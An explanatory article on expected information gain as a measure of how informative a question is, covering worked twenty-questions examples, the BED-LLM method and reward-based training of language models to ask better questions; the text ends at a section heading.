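# Expected information gain as a training reward for informative questions

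## What makes one question more informative than another?

Expected information gain (EIG) measures how much uncertainty the answer to a question will remove on average. The questioner can compute it before the answer arrives. Statisticians first used it to compare possible experiments, and psychologists later used it to judge how well people ask questions. Researchers now also use it to train language models, giving a model a higher reward for questions with higher EIG. A model that receives an unclear request often has to guess what the user meant, and a well-chosen question could make guessing unnecessary.

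The game of twenty questions shows how the measure works. One player secretly picks an object, and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. Suppose the object is one of eight animals: a chicken, a robin, a starling, a partridge, an elk, a buffalo, a fox or a hamster. The list comes from *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024), in which a small language model plays the game. Each animal is a *hypothesis*, a possible value of what the questioner wants to learn. The questioner's *belief* is the set of probabilities she gives to the hypotheses at some point in the conversation. At the start she has no reason to favour any animal, so each has a probability of one in eight.

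### Entropy and the average answer

*Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty in a set of probabilities. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. When n hypotheses are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ n. Eight animals therefore have three bits of entropy, four have two, and a single remaining animal has none. One bit is the uncertainty that disappears when the number of equally likely hypotheses halves.

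"Is it a bird?" splits the eight animals into two groups of four. Either answer leaves four animals and reduces the entropy from three bits to two, so the question yields one bit. "Is it a large hoofed animal?" fits only the elk and the buffalo. A "yes", with probability 1/4, would leave two animals and one bit of entropy. A "no", with probability 3/4, would leave six animals and 2.58 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 2.19 bits, so the expected gain is 3 − 2.19 = 0.81 bits.

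The information gained from "Is it a fox?" depends more on the answer. One time in eight the answer is "yes", which removes all three bits of entropy. The other seven times it is "no", which leaves seven animals and reduces the entropy by only 0.19 bits. On average the question yields 0.54 bits, about half as much as asking about birds.

All three results come from one formula. EIG is the entropy of the present belief minus the entropy that will remain, averaged over the possible answers:

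EIG(question) = H(hypothesis) − average over answers of H(hypothesis, given the answer)

A second formula gives the same number from the side of the answers:

EIG(question) = H(answer) − average over hypotheses of H(answer, given the hypothesis)

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing a language model's questions by their EIG, gives both forms. The two forms are equal because there are two ways to add up the total uncertainty about the animal and the answer. The first adds the uncertainty about the animal to the uncertainty about the answer that would remain for someone who knew the animal. The second adds the uncertainty about the answer to the uncertainty about the animal that would remain after hearing the answer. Both sums give the same total, and moving the second term of each sum to the other side of the equation shows that the two formulas are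 equal.

The second form is often easier to use. If the answerer is reliable and every question has a clear answer for every animal, knowing the animal determines the answer, so the subtracted term is zero and EIG equals the entropy of the answer. For a yes/no question, this entropy depends only on the probability of a "yes". It is highest, at one bit, when that probability is one half, which is why good players try to split the remaining possibilities evenly. Three even splits identify one animal among eight, and twenty would identify one object among about a million.

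The same question can become more or less informative as the questioner's beliefs change. Asking about large hoofed animals yields 0.81 bits at the start of the game. Once the questioner knows that the animal is not a bird, the elk and the buffalo make up half of the remaining animals, and the question yields a full bit. "Is it a mammal?" would yield one bit as an opening question, but it yields nothing after a "no" to "Is it a bird?", since only mammals remain. In a game from Mazzaccara and colleagues' paper, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 wasted its second turn on this question.

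### Unreliable answers and irrelevant ones

Now suppose the answerer gets one answer in ten wrong. After a "yes" to "Is it a bird?", the questioner can no longer rule out the mammals. Each bird now has a probability of 22.5% and each mammal 2.5%. The remaining entropy is 2.47 bits, so the question has removed only 0.53 bits, even though it still splits the animals evenly.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, a study of people and language models playing a version of the board game Battleship, give the general formula. If p is the probability that the true answer is "yes" and ε is the share of wrong answers, then

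EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H of a single number is the entropy of a yes/no event with that probability. The first term is the entropy of the answer that the questioner will hear, errors included, and the second is the part of it that comes from the errors alone. With an error rate of 10% the second term is 0.47 bits, and no yes/no question can yield more than 0.53.

| Question | Animals that fit | EIG with reliable answers | EIG with 10% wrong answers |
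|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a bird? | 4 of 8 | 1.00 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Is it a large hoofed animal? | 2 of 8 | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Is it a fox? | 1 of 8 | 0.54 bits | 0.25 bits |

When the answerer is unreliable, the order of the questions stays the same, but each question's expected information gain falls by about half. The best question then has a slightly lower expected gain than naming a single animal to a reliable answerer.

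The second formula also shows that a question can have an unpredictable answer and still be uninformative. Nobody could predict the answer to "Was the animal born on an even-numbered day?", which has an entropy of about one bit. But the answer would be just as unpredictable for someone who already knew that the animal was the fox. The two terms cancel, so the answer provides no information about which animal it is.

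Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a game about famous people in which the questioner already knows that the person is a man born in the twentieth century. The answer to "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" is very uncertain, with an entropy of 0.89 bits. Subtracting the 0.88 bits that would remain even if the questioner knew who he was leaves an EIG of 0.01 bits. The answer to "Is he European?" is about as hard to predict, at 0.97 bits, but it is clear for most candidates, so the subtracted term is 0.17 bits and the EIG is 0.80 bits. A system that selected questions only for unpredictable answers would rate the two almost equally. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

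### From experiments to people's questions

The statistician Dennis Lindley published this measure in 1956 in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He derived it from Claude Shannon's work on information and represented what the experimenter knows beforehand as a probability distribution, which is the "belief" in the animal game. The experiment is the question and its result is the answer. Lindley was thinking of research meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision, so his measure doesn't show how useful an answer is to someone who has to act on it.

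Psychologists had meanwhile been sorting questions by type. A *constraint-seeking question* asks about a feature that several hypotheses share, such as "Is it a mammal?" A *hypothesis-checking question*, which most psychologists call "hypothesis-scanning", names a single hypothesis, such as "Is it a dog?" *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search* (Ruggeri and Lombrozo, 2015) traces the distinction to Mosher and Hornsby (1966), who found that children ask more constraint-seeking questions as they grow older. EIG explains why this change is usually an improvement. A hypothesis-checking question splits the hypotheses as unevenly as possible, separating one from all the others.

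Guessing a single hypothesis is sometimes at least as informative as asking about a category. When two equally likely hypotheses remain, guessing one of them yields a full bit, the most any yes/no question can yield. A guess is also the better question when one hypothesis is much more likely than the rest. If the questioner gives the fox a 50% chance and divides the other 50% equally among the remaining seven animals, "Is it a fox?" yields one bit and "Is it a bird?" only 0.86.

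Ruggeri and Lombrozo tested whether people adjust to such differences. They asked 174 children and young adults in Livorno, Italy, to find out why a man was late for work, given ten cards with possible reasons. For some participants, all ten reasons were equally likely. For others, two reasons each explained 10 of 40 late arrivals, and the rest were much rarer. In the equal case, even the poorest constraint-seeking question, which covers two of the ten cards, has an EIG of 0.72 bits, while naming one card has an EIG of 0.47. (Ruggeri and Lombrozo report 0.15 for naming a card, but that is the gain after a "no", not the average over both answers.) In the unequal case, naming a common reason has an EIG of 0.81 bits and a one in four chance of finding the answer immediately.

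The participants did adapt, with constraint-seeking questions making up 41% of their questions when all reasons were equally likely and 26% when they were not. In the youngest group, about seven years old, the share fell from 32% to 15%, but with only 58 children this difference was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.079). Age mattered more for the overall level, as young adults asked constraint-seeking questions about half the time and both groups of children less than a quarter of the time.

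The wording of a question can hide its type. "Was it something to do with the bus?" sounds like a constraint-seeking question, but if only one card mentions a bus, it is no more informative than naming that card. About half of the young adults' hypothesis-checking questions took this form, compared with 5% of the youngest children's. The older participants had evidently learned what an efficient question sounds like, but sometimes asked questions that only sounded efficient. Rewarding a language model for the right kind of phrasing could have the same result. EIG avoids this problem because it depends on how the question divides the hypotheses.

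People do less well when they can choose from a wide range of questions. In *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) showed 40 people partly uncovered Battleship boards with three hidden ships and let them type almost any question. The game has about 1.6 million possible boards, and the researchers translated each question into a small program to compute its EIG exactly. Answers could be numbers or positions as well as "yes" or "no", so a question could yield more than one bit. Of the 605 usable questions, 289 were about the size of one or more ships, and 185 of those asked how many tiles long a particular ship was. Only 8% asked for the position of a tile belonging to a ship, which can be especially informative. Across the 18 boards, the correlation between how often people asked a question and its EIG averaged 0.16.

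Yet people could recognise good questions. In a second experiment, 45 others ranked six ready-made questions for each board, and their rankings correlated with EIG at 0.89 on average. Rothe and colleagues conclude that coming up with questions is the bottleneck. This is encouraging for training, which can also split the two tasks, with the model proposing questions and a separate calculation ranking them.

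Later studies show how well people ordinarily ask questions over whole games. In Grand and colleagues' version of Battleship, which allows only yes/no questions, 42 players averaged 0.35 bits per question, about two thirds of the 0.53-bit maximum at a 10% error rate. Only 2.8% of their questions were completely redundant. In *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task*, Testoni (2023) also found human questions with no expected gain in a collection of tens of thousands of dialogues about photographs. These questions clustered at particular points in the conversation. Human questions are thus a respectable standard for a model to reach, but they fall short of the maximum possible EIG.

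### Rewards, policies and simulated users

A language model writes text in small pieces, and at each step it computes probabilities for what might come next. Its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine these probabilities. In reinforcement learning, which is machine learning from rewards, such a model is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. In twenty questions, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next question. A *reward* is a number that scores an action or a series of actions. The training program uses rewards to adjust the parameters so that actions with high rewards become more likely in similar situations.

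Training takes thousands of games, far too many to play with human partners, so researchers usually have another language model answer the questions. This *user simulator* is given the hidden target and can be used in training or testing. For example, in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) train questioners with 7 and 14 billion parameters against a simulator with 72 billion. The simulator replies "Yes", "No" or, when the questioner has found the target, "Correct", and its parameters stay fixed throughout.

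A simulator can make mistakes, and the formula for wrong answers shows how much information is lost as a result. When Grand and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answer the human players' Battleship questions directly, 75% of its answers were correct. If the errors fell equally on "yes" and "no", a question that split the possibilities evenly would yield only 0.19 bits. Accuracy rose to 91% when the model reasoned step by step and wrote a short program to work out each answer. Battleship is unusually hard because the answerer has to read positions off a grid, so questions about animals should cause fewer errors.

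Two training methods are common in this field. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. At the start of the animal game, "Is it a bird?" and "Is it a fox?" could form such a pair. Training makes the preferred question more likely relative to the other. Developers can prepare all the pairs before training, so the model does not have to play new games while it learns. However, basic DPO ignores how much better the preferred question was.

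*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) has the model make several attempts from the same starting point and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the reward is EIG and the model's four attempts at an opening question are about birds, large hoofed animals, the fox and the hamster. The rewards are 1.00, 0.81, 0.54 and 0.54, which average 0.72. The bird question is 0.28 above the average, so training makes it considerably more likely. The hoofed-animal question becomes slightly more likely, and the other two become less likely. As the model improves, the average rises, so a question that was once above it may fall below it.

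GRPO works with any reward, and the most obvious choice is whether the questioner won the game. This is an *outcome reward*, which depends on the success of the whole task rather than the quality of each question. It measures what the designer wants, but a game can last twenty turns, and every question in it gets the same reward. Training therefore makes a useless question more likely if the model won the game, and an excellent question less likely if it lost. Over many games these errors tend to average out, because good questions turn up more often in games that end well. Learning is still slow, though, and it can stall when the model is weak. If a questioner wins one game in ten and plays in groups of eight, it loses every game in 43% of the groups. All eight rewards are then equal, so none is above the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

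A reward based on a game's outcome doesn't identify which questions were informative, as the fox game of Mazzaccara and colleagues shows. The untrained model asked about birds, then needlessly about mammals, then about a long tail, and then named the fox. After training, the model asked about birds, then about large hoofed animals, and then named the fox. Both versions won, so a reward for winning would not distinguish them. Hartmann and colleagues use an outcome reward that also accounts for speed, with 5 points for a correct guess and −1 for any other question. Simply adding these up gives the first game 2 points and the faster second game 3, but we can't tell from the totals that the question about mammals added the extra turn.

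EIG gives the question about birds a score of one bit and the question about mammals a score of zero. It scores each turn separately, whether or not the game ends in success. For that reason it cannot replace the outcome reward, since a model could collect high scores for informative questions without ever making a guess. Hartmann and colleagues therefore add the two rewards together. EIG is easy to calculate for a list of eight equally likely animals, but a language model in an open conversation has no such list. Researchers must first obtain the hypotheses and their probabilities from the model.

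## How is information gain computed from a language model's beliefs?

When asked, a language model can write a list of hypotheses with a probability beside each one, though it doesn't store such a list. BED-LLM (Bayesian experimental design with large language models), the question-choosing method of Choudhury and colleagues, relies on this ability and requires no training. At every turn, a program sends a series of requests to an ordinary language model, does arithmetic with the replies and chooses a question for the user.

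### One turn of BED-LLM

Suppose the answer to "Is it a bird?" in the animal game was "no". The program prompts the model for a single list of about 15 animals that fit the conversation so far, because separate requests produce too little variety. When Choudhury and colleagues prompted a model 200 times for a famous person who fitted the same conversation, most of the replies came from a handful of names, including Vincent van Gogh. The program also includes an instruction in the prompt to vary the entries, and it raises the setting that makes the model's word choice more random.

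Some hypotheses on the list will contradict earlier answers. In one game about celebrities, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks among its 15 names after the answerer had confirmed that the target was a man associated with civil rights. BED-LLM therefore has the model estimate how probable each earlier answer would be if a given hypothesis were true, and discards the hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 20%. Hypotheses from the previous turn stay on the list if they also fit the newest answer. When too few remain, the program prompts the model for more, in up to three rounds. It then gives all the remaining hypotheses the same probability, since the model's own probabilities favour a few famous names too heavily.

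Next, the model writes 15 candidate questions. In guessing games, the prompt includes the list of hypotheses and an instruction to write questions that split it about evenly. For every pair of question and hypothesis, the program then prompts the model to answer as if that hypothesis were the hidden target. Usually the program can read the probability of a "yes" directly from the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, which is more precise than collecting several written answers and counting them.

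The estimate needs nothing else. If there are N hypotheses, pₙ is the probability of a "yes" under hypothesis n, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then

EIG ≈ H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(p_N)] / N

This is the answer-based formula for EIG, with the N listed hypotheses standing in for all possible ones. For a multiple-choice question, pₙ(y) is the probability of answer y under hypothesis n, p̄(y) is its average over the hypotheses, and the estimate becomes

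EIG ≈ −Σ_y p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y) + (1/N) Σₙ Σ_y pₙ(y) log₂ pₙ(y)

where Σ_y adds over the possible answers and Σₙ over the hypotheses.

Suppose the elk, the buffalo, the fox and the hamster remain after filtering, and the model has written three candidate questions. The table shows made-up but plausible probabilities of a "yes" answer for each animal, with entropies in bits.

| Question | Elk | Buffalo | Fox | Hamster | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the animal is known | EIG |
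|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have hooves? | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Is it a fox? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Is it cute? | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The four probabilities for "Is it cute?" average 0.5, so the answer has an entropy of one bit. The entropies of the answer for each of the four animals are 0.97, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.88 bits, which average 0.93, so the EIG is only 0.07 bits. The program asks about hooves instead. If the answer is "yes", the program removes the fox and the hamster from the list, because the model gave that answer a probability of only 1% for each of them. When only one hypothesis remains, the program guesses it.

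Fifteen hypotheses are a small sample of all animals or celebrities, but the program only has to find the best candidate question. Choudhury and colleagues checked this at one turn of a game in which the target was the actor Saoirse Ronan. They ranked five questions using hypothesis lists of different lengths. The order was the same with 10 hypotheses as with 85, although the EIG values needed longer lists to stabilize. A single turn is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short list can be enough.

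The filter is cruder than the Bayesian updating that the EIG formula assumes, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed answer under it and then rescales. After a "yes" to "Is it cute?", Bayes' rule would raise the hamster from 25% to 35% and lower the buffalo to 15%. BED-LLM would lose this weak evidence and leave all four animals at 25%, because none of them falls below the filter's threshold. If the model is badly wrong about a fact, the filter removes the true target and will remove it again whenever the model proposes it. Choudhury and colleagues chose this compromise because full Bayesian updating would take far more calls to the model.

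### Which uncertainty to measure

The hypothesis-based and answer-based formulas for EIG agree only if all the probabilities come from a single joint distribution over hypotheses and answers, and a language model's probabilities often don't. For example, one can compute the probability that the hidden animal is an elk and has hooves in two ways. The first multiplies the model's probability of "elk" by its probability that an elk has hooves. The second multiplies its probability that the hidden animal has hooves by its probability of "elk" given that it does. The two results should be equal, but in general they differ.

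In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal found similar inconsistencies when they asked three models for the probabilities of future events. If they asked about related events in separate conversations, the replies broke a basic rule of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of cases, and the smaller Gemma-4-31B, also from Google, did so in one case out of 30.

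A designer has to decide which of the model's probabilities to trust. BED-LLM uses the model's uncertainty about answers, which a single number can describe when the question is yes/no. Choudhury and colleagues also tested a method in which the model is hypothetically given each possible answer and the program calculates the entropy of its probabilities for the hidden target. This entropy is a poor measure of what the questioner still has to learn, because nobody can list all the possible targets and the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few of them. It is also slow to calculate. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, 100 games took more than 41 hours, compared with two and a half for BED-LLM.

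The opposite choice could be better in a task with few hypotheses and long, free-form answers, such as deciding between two diagnoses from a patient's own account. Designers also have some freedom in defining the hypotheses. When the task is to find out what code a user wants, two programs can look different but do the same job, so Choudhury and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the code's output would be more meaningful than uncertainty about its text.

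BED-LLM also allows the answer to be uncertain when the hypothesis is known. Earlier methods, including the training method of Mazzaccara and colleagues, assumed that each hypothesis determines the answer, which reduces EIG to the entropy of the answer. That assumption holds for "Does it have hooves?" but not for "Is it cute?" If every probability in the table were rounded to "yes" or "no", the fox and the hamster would count as cute and the elk and the buffalo would not. "Is it cute?" would then split the animals evenly and have an EIG of one bit, the same as "Does it have hooves?"

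The simplification doesn't save time, because both parts of the estimate use the same answer probabilities. It is probably least harmful in games about concrete objects, where most sensible questions have clear answers. But when Choudhury and colleagues tested it on film tastes, choosing questions by the entropy of the answer did no better than plain prompting.

### What each part contributes

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and miscellaneous "things". The questioner knew the category but not the list of targets. After every turn, the researchers took the questioner's best guess without counting it as a question, and they report how often the final guess was right. The table gives the percentages for GPT-4o, including variants of BED-LLM that each change one part.

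| How GPT-4o chooses the question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split, with fixed answers | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM (full EIG) | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM with the entropy of the answer only | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM with uncertainty over hypotheses | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 25 | 52 | 19 |
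| BED-LLM with the model's own choice of question | 70 | 50 | 42 |

On animals, questions that split the possibilities evenly give most of the benefit. The five-point difference there between answer entropy and full EIG could by itself be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about three points. But chance is an unlikely explanation because full EIG beat answer entropy for all six models in the study and on all three sets of targets, by an average of 13 points. The difference was largest for celebrities, perhaps because questions about people are more often ambiguous, or hard to answer even for someone who knows who the person is.

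Removing the filter hurt performance most on animals, where GPT-4o fell to 25%, well below plain prompting. The program still calculated EIG the same way, but its lists included animals that earlier answers had ruled out. A question can split such a list perfectly and still provide no information. The effect was less uniform on the other target sets. Without the filter, BED-LLM did worse than plain prompting in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and target set, and as well or better in the rest.

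In the last variant, the model saw the same candidate questions as BED-LLM and picked the one it judged most informative. This raised GPT-4o's success on animals from 45% to 70%, with much less computation than calculating EIG. On the two other sets, however, GPT-4o did worse this way than when it reasoned before writing a question. Unlike the people who ranked Battleship questions for Rothe and colleagues, these models fell well short of the EIG calculation, so calculating EIG explicitly still helped.

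Choudhury and colleagues also tried showing the model the whole conversation when it estimated the answers. This lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons, including from 93% to 86% for GPT-4o on animals. A hypothesis such as "elk" already contains everything needed to answer a question about it, and the earlier exchanges seem to have been a distraction. BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different model answered the questions, which matters because real users won't answer exactly as the questioner's model predicts.

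Other researchers have had mixed results with the method. When Hartmann and colleagues rebuilt it for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it beat the plain model on plants but did worse on animals. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Kriz, Berthon and colleagues applied it to Gemma-4-E4B, another small model from Google. The method did only modestly better than the same model with reasoning switched on, and in some categories it did worse than the model without reasoning. They suspect that the small model's hypotheses and answer probabilities were too poor to support the calculation. Small size can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's Llama-3.1-8B went from 8% to 63% on animals in the original study. Scoring may account for part of the difference, since Hartmann and colleagues count a win only if the questioner uses one of its 20 questions to make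 the correct guess.

The models in the original study are also old now, and newer ones may need less help updating their beliefs. In games about 40 animals, Filbry and colleagues compared models' own belief updates with Bayesian updates calculated from each model's answer probabilities. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the correct animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian calculation did. Reasoning narrowed the gap considerably for the three models that had it, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models may not need BED-LLM's restrictions on belief updating. The filter would then be less important, but someone would still have to decide how to score the questions.

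### Looking several questions ahead

BED-LLM scores a question by its immediate gain, but a question can also be valuable because it leads to better ones. An earlier method, *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tries to account for this by having the model simulate how the conversation might continue. For each candidate question, the model sorts the remaining possibilities by whether the answer would be "yes" or "no". It then writes follow-up questions for each group and sorts again, building a tree of possible conversations up to three questions deep.

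The method assumes fixed answers, so the information gained at each split is the entropy of the answer. Hu and colleagues adjust this score to penalise uneven splits more heavily:

score = H(p) / (1 + |p − (1 − p)| / λ)

Here p is the share of possibilities for which the answer is "yes", and a smaller λ makes the penalty stronger. With λ = 1, an even split keeps its score of 1, while the score for a split of one quarter to three quarters falls from 0.81 to 0.54. The program adds up the scores along each branch of the tree. It weights the two answers by their probabilities and gives all follow-up questions from the same point equal weight. Then it asks the candidate question with the highest expected total.

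The method raised GPT-4's success rate in the game 20 Questions, played with a set of 111 common items, from 50.5% to 71.2% when the model had the full list of possible targets. When the model had to write its own list, its success rate rose only from 48.6% to 55.3%. The quality of the hypotheses thus limited the benefit of planning, as it did in BED-LLM. Across five models and five sets of tasks, including simplified medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting, the average relative improvement over plain prompting was 38.1%.

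Looking one step ahead was already effective, and looking further ahead helped gradually. The penalty for uneven splits made little difference in tests with GPT-3.5, raising success on common items from 41.4% to 44.2% and lowering it slightly in troubleshooting. Hu and colleagues point out that fixed answers have a weakness, since a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. Their program has to put the disease in either the "yes" or the "no" group, whereas BED-LLM can give each answer a probability.

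### Questions with open answers

The EIG estimate sums terms over every possible answer, so BED-LLM allows only yes/no and multiple-choice questions. An open-ended question such as "What is it made of?" has no complete list of answers. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) let models ask such questions about everyday objects and measured the information gained after each answer. Its main measure tracks a set of weights for properties such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance" and doesn't use a list of objects.

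After each answer, a language model scores how strongly the reply supports various properties. If the object is "shiny and metallic", it might score "metal" at 0.9, "steel" at 0.7 and "aluminium" at 0.6. The program multiplies each property's weight by e raised to the power of its score and rescales the weights to add up to one. The gain is the distance between the new weights and the old ones:

gain = Σ new weight × log(new weight / old weight)

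with the sum running over all properties. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the belief has changed, whether or not it has moved towards the truth. It also depends on a technical choice. A property that hasn't come up before has no old weight, so the formula uses one trillionth in its place. If the property ends up with 10% of the weight, it alone adds about 3.7 bits. The measure therefore strongly favours answers that introduce new properties.

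Hutson and colleagues' other measure uses ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. It keeps only the objects that match at least one fact implied by the answer, then calculates the gain from how much the number of objects fell.

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B played one game for each of 858 objects, with up to 50 questions per game. An information gain one standard deviation higher was associated with a 43% shorter expected game on the property measure and a 19% shorter one on the ConceptNet measure. These correlations may not be due to the quality of the questions, because an easily recognised object could produce both informative answers and a short game.

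Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence that the choice of questions matters. Without special instructions, Llama found the object in 39.4% of games. It tended to get stuck repeating one type of question, such as asking "Is it made in Ohio?" and then asking the same about New York. When Hutson and colleagues forbade it from asking the same type of question twice in a row, success rose to 80.0%. When they allowed only open-ended questions and direct guesses, it reached 97.4%. Part of that last increase comes from the answers, since an open answer can convey much more than the single bit of a "yes" or "no". Yet only 5.9% of the model's questions were open-ended when it was free to choose, even though it could evidently use the answers well.

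### The cost of every turn

With 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions, BED-LLM needs 225 answer probabilities to choose one question, one for each pair. It also has to generate the hypotheses and check them against every earlier answer, so a hypothesis that first appears at the tenth turn needs nine checks. When Choudhury and colleagues ran 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, the games took 26 minutes with plain prompting, 45 minutes when the model chose among candidate questions itself, and almost two and a half hours with BED-LLM.

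The difference is larger in comparisons with trained models, which write their questions directly. Kriz and colleagues measured 2,376 seconds per game for BED-LLM and 39 seconds for their trained model, a factor of 61. Hartmann and colleagues found factors of 25 to 36. In a game of 20 questions, 2,376 seconds is about two minutes per question, longer than most users would wait in a conversation.

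*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes training as a way to do the EIG calculation once, in advance, instead of at every turn. The program calculates EIG during training and uses it as a reward for the questions that the model writes. Kriz and colleagues trained their model for 250 steps of about 47 seconds each, or a little over three hours in total. By their timings, BED-LLM takes that long to play five games.

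## How is a model trained to ask questions with high expected gain?

To train a model, a program can use EIG either to sort the model's questions into good and bad ones before training starts or to score new questions while the model plays. How much either method can achieve depends partly on how well the model already asks questions.

### How well untrained models ask

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, measured this with a game called Guess My City. The questioner had 30 turns to name a target city. The target was one of the world's 40 most populous cities, so the questioner began with 5.32 bits of uncertainty. After each answer, an 8-billion-parameter model removed the cities it ruled out, and a program recorded the drop in entropy. Each questioner played 120 games with the list of remaining cities in its prompt and 120 with only the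 conversation.

| Questioner | Games won, with list | Bits per question, with list | Games won, without list | Bits per question, without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0.64 | 81% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 77% | 0.42 | 8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 100% | 0.65 | 94% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 100% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 100% | 0.78 | 93% | 0.42 |

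Reasoning helped most when the model couldn't see the list. In that setting, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, won 8% of its games when it wrote its questions directly and 94% when it reasoned first. Comparing the two 30-billion-parameter models is less reliable for isolating the effect of reasoning, because they are separate releases rather than one model with reasoning switched on or off. Without the list, even the best questioner gained only 0.42 bits per question, less than half of what an even split would yield.

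The models asked better questions than their low win rates suggest. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B collected an average of 4.95 bits per game, out of the 5.32 needed to identify the city. But it wasn't given the list of 40 cities, so it may have treated many others as possible. The prompt also prohibited questions "that reveal the specific target", which may have discouraged guessing.

Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the reasoning models had considered before choosing one. Without the list, Qwen3-8B considered about ten per turn, and 19% of the time it chose the one that would have removed the most uncertainty, about twice as often as a random choice would. Its chosen questions yielded 0.41 bits on average, while the best ones it considered would have yielded 0.94. This comparison is harsh because it scores each question by the answer for the actual city, so "Is it Lagos?"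 scores very well when the city is Lagos. With the list, the best questions that the larger model considered averaged 1.40 bits, more than the expected gain of any yes/no question, so part of the gap is due to luck.

Reasoning doesn't help every model. When Kriz and colleagues turned it on for an untrained Gemma-4-E4B playing twenty questions, the model solved fewer games in all four categories they tested.

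Larger models have trouble late in a game of twenty questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the game. Entropy fell quickly at first and then often levelled off, because late questions failed to separate similar candidates. Models whose questions had a higher average EIG generally found the target more often, but some models with similar EIG had quite different success rates. When the researchers gave several models the same finished conversations and had each name the target, stronger models were right more often, so part of the difference in success came from how well a model uses the answers.

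*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested whether six frontier models could identify a target paragraph in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs by asking yes/no questions. Each model got exactly as many questions as it would need if every question split the remaining paragraphs in half, from two questions for four paragraphs to ten for 1,024. A second copy of the same model answered, seeing only the target paragraph. Five of the models won between 45 and 56 of their 68 games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 28.

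Many opening questions were too narrow. The share that received a "yes" ranged from 49% for the two best-balanced models to 22% for the model with the narrowest questions, and a question that fits 22% of the paragraphs yields at most 0.76 bits. The problem was as large with eight paragraphs as with 1,024, so long prompts can't explain it. Across the six models, information per question correlated with the win rate at 0.88. However, Potash estimated the information from the balance of "yes" and "no" answers, and nearly all of the weakest model's clearest answering errors were wrong "no"s. Such errors would lose games and also make the questions look narrower than they were.

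### Rewards for winning

Some early training on this game rewarded quick wins rather than any measure of information. For *LMRL Gym*, a collection of tasks for testing reinforcement learning methods, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) trained versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The questioner received −1 for every question that didn't name the hidden object and 0 for the one that did, so a game's total lay between −20 and 0. The training data consisted of 100,000 computer-generated games about 158 objects, and the questioner won 31% of the games.

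Abdulhai and colleagues report results on a scale where 50 is the average of those games and 100 is the maximum. A model trained to imitate the games scored 57.1, and one trained to imitate only the most successful games scored 77.1. The best training method reached 87.1. It trained the model to predict the remaining reward at each point in a game, then favoured words with higher predictions. PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model plays new games as it learns, reached 72.9. GPT-4 scored 95.7 with only a prompt and some examples. Abdulhai and colleagues think this is most likely because the simulator was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5, a closely related model.

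Rewarding success can improve play, but these scores don't show whether the questions became more informative. In the city game, Pedrozo and colleagues included Paprika, a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers had trained it on language games using only success as the reward. Without the list of cities, Paprika gained 0.40 bits per question and won 78% of its games, while the original Llama gained 0.35 bits and won 81%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

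### Pairs of good and bad questions

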